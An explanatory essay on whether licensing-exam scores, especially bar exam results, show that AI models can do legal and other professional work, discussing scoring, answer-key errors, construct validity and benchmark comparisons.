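If an evaluator changes an exam's format, a model's score may no longer be comparable to the pass mark. Many multiple-choice questions on Japan's bar exam, for example, contain several statements, and the candidate must judge all of them. Earlier researchers had split these questions into separate true-or-false items, which are easier for a model to handle. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) kept the official questions and scoring.

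The scoring penalizes scattered errors heavily. In a group of five linked questions worth 4 points, a candidate gets 4 points for five correct answers, 2 points for four and nothing for three or fewer. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right and a 41% chance of getting exactly four, so it earns about 2.1 of the 4 points on average. Scored question by question, its accuracy is 80%, but it earns only 53% of the official points.

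The multiple-choice part of the 2024 exam had a maximum of 175 points. Candidates needed 93 points to pass, including at least 40% of the points in each of constitutional, civil and criminal law. Shin ran each version of GPT-4.1 three times, with these average results:

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average score | With a second step to check its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, shown five sample questions | 68.3 | 76.3 |
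| Trained further on 2,770 true-or-false items | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained further on 460 questions in the official format | 92.3 | 94.7 |

The model trained on true-or-false items had far more practice questions than the model trained on official questions, but it did much worse on the real exam. Success on the simplified version therefore predicted the official score poorly.

The best version passed by less than two points on average. Without the checking step, the same model averaged just below the pass mark, but its best run scored exactly 93. An evaluator who reported only that run could have announced a pass, which is a good reason to publish every run. Shin also tested only the multiple-choice part of the Japanese exam, not the essay part, and warns that the result does not show that the model is competent to practise law.

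The GPT-4 bar test was closer to the real exam than the true-or-false version of the Japanese one was. It covered all three parts, used official questions and applied the usual weights, but the conditions differed from those in an exam hall. Human candidates have twelve hours over two days, with 30 minutes for each essay and an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question. They have to divide their own time, whereas the testers gave GPT-4 its written questions one part at a time, which may have helped it to cover every part. The testers also averaged its multiple-choice score over many runs, while a person gets one attempt. Averaging makes the estimate more reliable and doesn't favour the model.

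Time limits can also affect a model's score. Karp and colleagues gave their models one hour for the multiple-choice test, the same as human candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet had to make many calls to the search system for each question, and the provider limited how fast it could make them. It finished only 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right, for an official score of 40%. At the same accuracy on all 50 questions, it would have scored about 67%. The official score is the right one for a claim about sitting the exam under its rules, but 67% is a better estimate of how much Polish procurement law the system could get right.

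### Faulty answer keys

A score can also be too low because the exam's official answer key contains mistakes, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly loses the mark.

On a 50-question test, each error in the answer key lowers a model's score by two percentage points if the model answered that question correctly. Suppose a model gets 49 questions right, but the key is wrong on three of those and nobody notices. The model will score 92% instead of 98%, and readers will think it made four mistakes instead of one.

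Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are close to the maximum. Suppose a 200-question exam has four wrong official answers. A candidate who understands everything will score 196. A model that has memorised the published key will score 200, so a perfect score would be a sign of contamination. The best models in the study of investment exams scored more than 97% on the first-level papers, so even a few bad questions could account for much of the shortfall from 100%.

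Correcting an answer key can bias the score upward if the evaluator rechecks only the answers marked wrong, because the score can then rise but never fall. Some answers marked right may also be mistaken, because the model made the same error as the person who wrote the key. The evaluator should recheck a sample of those too, and preferably have the rechecking done by experts who don't know which answers came from the model.

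Errors in the official answers are a minor worry for GPT-4's bar score. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in real exams, where the examiners could see if strong candidates kept choosing a different answer from the official one. Even if four of the 200 official answers were wrong, correcting them would change GPT-4's accuracy by at most two percentage points, or about three points on the scaled score.

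## What a licensing exam says about a model's ability

Suppose that GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 was exactly right. The press release from Katz's university treated it as proof that AI could perform complex legal tasks at least as well as people. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes an argument roughly like this:

1. The exam samples the knowledge that the work requires.
2. People who pass usually have other abilities that the work requires and the exam does not test.
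3. Models that pass have those other abilities too.
4. So a model that passes can do the work.

Passing an AP exam doesn't show that a model can do a profession's work, because the exam samples a college course. The bar exam is better evidence because it samples some of the work lawyers do.

### What the bar exam covers

The bar exam tests subjects that new lawyers must know to avoid harming clients, such as contracts, evidence and criminal procedure, but it leaves out a lot. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* argues that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research novel issues or negotiate. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) says the exam's emphasis on speed and memorisation bears little resemblance to legal practice. Both articles favour other routes into the profession, such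 as Oregon's, where some graduates practise under supervision and submit a portfolio of their work.

The bar examiners have conceded part of this by redesigning the exam. NCBE based the new exam, the NextGen UBE, on a nationwide analysis of legal practice. NCBE's *About the NextGen UBE* lists seven skills the exam tests: legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling, negotiation, and managing client relationships. The legal journalist Sloan reports that the new exam relies less on memorising laws and takes nine hours instead of twelve. Candidates will get legal materials to work from for questions on trusts and estates until at least February 2028.

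These changes should make a model's score somewhat more informative, because the exam relies less on recalling rules, which is one of the things models do best. But candidates still type their answers on a laptop, working from a written description of the situation. For example, a question about a landlord who wants to evict a tenant can test whether candidates know which facts to find out, but a real client may not mention that the tenant is her brother, that they never signed a lease, and that she is mostly angry about something he said. It is also too early to know whether people with high NextGen scores become better lawyers, since the first candidates have only just started work.

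### What a pass says about a person

Clients assume that someone who passed the bar can also do things the exam didn't test, such as meeting a deadline or admitting when they don't know something. Nevada's bar examiners helped set up a study of whether bar scores predict such abilities. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam Study Findings* (2023) explains that the study tested the premise that a higher score means a better qualified lawyer.

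The researchers contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada exam between 2014 and February 2020, and 524 took part. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated these lawyers on 26 skills from 1 to 5. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on their first attempt at the exam got ratings about 0.2 points (4% of the five-point scale) higher from judges, 0.1 points (2%) higher from supervisors and no higher from colleagues. UC Law SF (2025), whose dean was one of the researchers, reports their conclusion that the exam falls short as "a robust indicator" of a good lawyer.

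The study probably understates the link between bar scores and lawyers' ratings. Everyone in it had eventually passed the exam, and a test that separates good candidates from hopeless ones may not distinguish well among the good ones. Similarly, height matters a lot for becoming a professional basketball player but much less for which professional scores most. Nearly all the ratings were between 3 and 5, so 0.2 points is a tenth of the range used. The lawyers also chose their own raters. Bar scores explained up to 12% of the variation in a group's ratings, which corresponds to a nontrivial correlation of about 0.35. However, about half of the 84 lawyers who had failed at their first attempt got average ratings or better.

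Evidence from elsewhere is mixed too. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline as those who passed on their first. But only about one American lawyer in 400 faced discipline in 2019, so discipline is a poor measure of how good the rest were. In an experiment published in 2021, Foster gave a simulated multiple-choice bar exam to 16 practising lawyers with excellent reputations. None passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. They had no reason to try hard, but evidently a good lawyer can do badly on the bar exam.

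A pass is therefore some evidence of a person's ability, but clients also rely on the three years of law school before it and on an employer who would notice if the new lawyer was incompetent. GPT-4 passed without either, scoring 28 points above the pass mark of 270, which is less than one standard deviation. If a difference of that size is weak evidence of how good a human lawyer is, it is probably weak evidence of how good GPT-4 is.

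### Construct validity and the size of models

The third step of the argument depends on the exam's construct validity, which can change with the kind of candidate. A spelling test is a reasonable measure of how much a child reads, because children who read a lot tend to spell well. The same inference fails for a spellchecker, because its accuracy doesn't come from reading.

Psychologists assess construct validity by checking which scores vary together. If people who do well on one arithmetic test also do well on others, a common ability probably explains it, and statisticians can estimate that ability as a "latent factor". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains why this method can fail for language models. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a factor that looks like reasoning ability may mostly measure model size.

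A model's bar exam score can predict how well it drafts contracts without measuring drafting ability. Suppose a small model scores 40 on the exam and 30 on drafting, a medium-sized model scores 60 and 50, and a large one scores 80 and 70. The exam scores predict the drafting scores only because both depend on model size. If a developer then trains the medium-sized model on thousands of practice questions, its exam score could rise to 80 while its drafting score stays at 50.

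Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its test scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor models leave out size. The "scaling law" models that computer scientists use include size or something close to it, but leave out measurement error. Kearns fitted all three kinds to results from a public ranking of language models. The combined model fitted the data better than the factor models and did not produce the dominant factor that they did, which apparently stood in for size. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the scaling-law model.

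The data covered general reasoning tasks, so they cannot show whether a bar exam measures legal ability. They are, however, a good reason to compare models of the same size.

Another check is to change a question's wording without changing what it tests. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) gave 60 models 30 certification exams for software testers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 scored at least 65% on every exam. The best models' scores fell when the researchers altered the questions. These changes would probably not have confused a person who understood the material, so part of each original score must have measured familiarity with the usual wording.

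### Exam scores and work scores

The most direct way to test the third step is to give the same models an exam and some realistic work. Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal databases that now also builds AI models, did this in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). *Thomson* tested models on multiple-choice bar questions and several other sets of legal tasks. In the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, models carry out legal assignments using software tools. PRBench Hard consists of difficult professional problems that experts wrote. Query Sufficiency tests whether a model detects that a question lacks necessary facts, such as which state's law applies. The table gives the larger models' scores out of 100.

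| Model | Bar exam, multiple choice | Harvey legal assignments | PRBench Hard | Query Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9 | 55.5 | 29.3 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 31.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6 | 76.1 | 31.3 | 51.0 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 90.8 | 85.7 | 31.6 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3 | 80.9 | 28.6 | 55.8 |
| Snowdon 1.0 Large | 88.0 | 56.3 | 29.2 | 51.1 |
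| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.8 | 70.6 | 29.2 | 52.7 |

Of the seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the bar exam and worst on the legal assignments, so anyone who used the exam to choose a model for these assignments would have picked the worst one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about one point lower on the exam and 31 points higher on the assignments. The correlation between exam and assignment scores is only about 0.1, but seven models are far too few to measure it well, and the true figure could easily be strongly positive.

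Snowdon and Thomson offer the cleanest comparison because Thomson Reuters made both from Qwen3.5, so size cannot explain the differences between them. Snowdon, a version that the company and Imperial College London retrained to change its values, scored one point higher than Qwen3.5 on the bar exam but 14 points lower on the assignments. Thomson, which had much more training for professional work, scored 4 points higher than Qwen3.5 on the exam and 15 points higher on the assignments.

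Thomson Reuters has an interest in showing that its models are good at legal work, so comparisons among other developers' models are more trustworthy. Gemini's low score may be partly due to the testing software. Google's smaller Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, scoring 88.8 on the bar exam and just over 30 on the assignments, so Google's models may not work well with that software. A law firm that used similar software would have the same trouble, though, and couldn't predict it from a bar exam score.

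The Query Sufficiency scores are low for models that know so much law. A bar exam question always contains enough facts to make one of the four answers the best. A model could therefore get every question right without ever having to flag missing facts, which lawyers have to do all the time.

Errors can also accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake about 66% of the time. On a real assignment, a model can check its work and correct an early mistake, but a multiple-choice exam does not test that ability either.

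The link between exams and work looks stronger when the tasks resemble each other. *LexRubric* (2026) compares models on written exam questions and on legal consultations. With GPT-5 grading the written answers to both, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.8 across eleven of the stronger models. Using the same grader probably explains some of the agreement. The order still changes near the top. Qwen3-Max beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by almost 13 points on the exam questions (78.5 to 65.9) but scored slightly lower on the consultations (69.0 to 69.4).

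Multiple-choice scores can be a poor guide even to written exams. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective Indian law exams by 8 to 25 points on average. But on a written paper about legal practice and procedure, all five graders gave it lower marks than a human candidate, and it averaged 68 to the candidate's 82. Karp and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier research on Brazil's bar exam, where models did well on the multiple-choice stage and much worse on the stage that required legal argument and formal documents.

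Tax and finance results suggest that the choice of work test also matters. Thomson scored 88% on Thomson Reuters' own tax questions, which came with supporting documents. In tests by Vals AI, an outside firm, it scored 44% on tax and 39% on financial research tasks. "Good at tax" is therefore too vague a claim to test, and a buyer would need to know whether someone else will find the documents.

Current models may still be good at legal work. Chen and colleagues also had practising legal experts write questions from their own work and rate the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 got 90 out of 100 for legal soundness and 78 for usefulness, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 89 and 79. These ratings are much better evidence than a bar exam score that a model can help lawyers, because the experts were rating the sort of help they might want.

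### What a wrong answer costs

In most exams, a wrong answer loses a mark regardless of what the mistake would lead to at work. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) illustrates why this matters. The study tested a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 14 exams that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had set for prospective reactor operators. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up.

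The ordinary model got 52% of the answers right and failed every exam paper. Hwang and colleagues then trained it on 3,577 practice questions with worked reasoning and let it search official handbooks. The improved version got 79.8% right and passed 8 of the 14 papers. Hwang and colleagues note that nobody would call a person with that record reliably qualified.

The improved version still gets one answer in five wrong. On the exam, each wrong answer lowers the score by 2 percentage points. If an operator relied on the model for 50 answers in a week, about ten would be wrong, and one wrong answer about cooling the reactor could matter more than the 40 correct ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend the system only as an assistant to a licensed operator, who would keep the authority to decide.

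Human candidates can pass with 80% too, but they must also pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test before the NRC lets them run a reactor. The general exam has no questions on regulations or emergency procedures, and it does not test whether someone stays aware of what is happening around them. A person who is unsure at work can also ask a colleague. The 80% pass mark makes sense as one part of that system, and a model that reaches it has met only one of the requirements.

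The average also hides the model's weakness with diagrams. The model got 83% of the text-only questions right but only 68% of those with diagrams. Good answers on thermodynamics can make up for diagram mistakes in an exam score, but they don't help an operator who misreads a diagram of the cooling system.

Legal work has the same problem on a smaller scale. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline may lose the client's whole case, while a bar exam question about deadlines is worth no more than any other.

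### The case for exams

Exams still have advantages over most tests of AI, including a fixed scale for comparing models released years apart. Models have improved greatly on the LSAT, whatever it measures. GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a language model has now reached 180, the maximum. The paper gives the median for people admitted to Harvard Law School as 174.

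Human exam scores are also a useful comparison. According to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026), 44,472 people took the multiple-choice half of the bar exam in July 2026, and their average scaled score was 140.7. GPT-4's 2023 score of about 157 is still well above that. The human average was 142.4 a year earlier, so a model whose score stayed the same would have gained on the average candidate without improving. This is another reason to measure a model's progress by its scaled score.

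A licensing exam can be more useful for ruling out incapable models than for identifying capable ones. Suppose 40 of 100 models can do a certain kind of legal work, and that 38 of those 40 pass the exam, along with 30 of the other 60. Before the exam, the chance that any given model can do the work is 40%. A pass raises it to 56%, and a fail lowers it to 6%.

For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on 200 practical tasks from an exam in office software. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, but both scored far below the 60% that the researchers used as a reference mark. GPT-5.5 scored 62% on basic Excel tasks, the best single category. These results suggest that passing a bar exam is not good evidence that a model can also format a spreadsheet. However, the models had to produce each answer in a single turn, and the scores measure their ability only under that condition. They might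 do better if they could inspect the document and try again.

### Exams that strong models all pass

In the example of the 100 models, a pass was evidence that a model could do the work because half of the unsuitable models failed. Now suppose that all the models improve at exams and all 100 pass, but still only 40 can do the work. The chance that a model with a pass can do the work is then 40%, the same as before the exam.

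This has largely happened to the multiple-choice bar exam. GPT-4 got about 76% of its questions right in 2023. On the questions that Chen and colleagues used, which may have been easier or harder, the lowest score in the table above is 87%. The seven models' exam scores are within 9 points of each other, but their scores on the legal assignments differ by up to 31 points.

Chance makes it hard to rank models that all score near the top. Suppose one model gets 97% of all possible bar questions right and another gets 95%. On a 200-question exam, if their errors are independent, the weaker model will equal or beat the stronger one almost one time in five. The exam would need nearly 800 questions for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. The difference could still matter in legal work, because the stronger model makes 40% fewer mistakes.

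Harder exams still separate models. On the Thai bar essays, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that eight models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30. More recently, *NitiBench+* (2026) graded answers to Thai legal questions to a bar standard in 17 areas of law, apparently out of 10. When the models could search the law in force, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.8 across those areas, Gemini 4 Carbon 7.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol 7.3. These scores leave some room for improvement, although the top two are already very close.

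A score ceiling can also make a model look weaker than it is. A good 18-year-old and a research mathematician would both get a 5 in AP Calculus. AI models have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but no AP score could have revealed that ability because the exam has no questions that require it. Similarly, a perfect LSAT score of 180 doesn't show whether a model reached it easily or only just.

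Developers can write harder tests themselves, but the evaluation is then not independent. Thomson Reuters built 20 private tests with more than 11,000 questions and tasks, partly because public tests leak into training data and become too easy. Its experts can keep the tests secret and replace the easy questions, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of how its own model did.

### Which claims need evidence from work

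A sound exam score is enough to support some claims about a model, but most claims about its ability to do a job require testing it on that job's tasks. The table uses legal work as an example, and the same distinctions apply to medicine and accounting.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model got 95.9% of these bar questions right. | The exam score |
| It would have passed this state's bar exam. | A score on the whole exam, including essays marked to the examiners' standard |
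| It is better at bar questions than last year's model. | Both models' scores under the same conditions, with neither near the maximum |
| It knows the law that new lawyers need. | The exam score, plus results on new and reworded questions |
| It can draft contracts. | Contracts it has drafted, graded by people who draft them |
| It is the best model for a law firm. | A comparison of models on that firm's work, using the software the firm would use |
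| The firm can rely on it without checking. | The rate and cost of serious errors on a large sample of real work |

The last claim needs far more evidence than people tend to expect. Suppose a firm has a model redo 100 finished assignments from its files and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a firm that does 2,000 such assignments a year, that would be 60 serious errors. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 assignments without a serious error.
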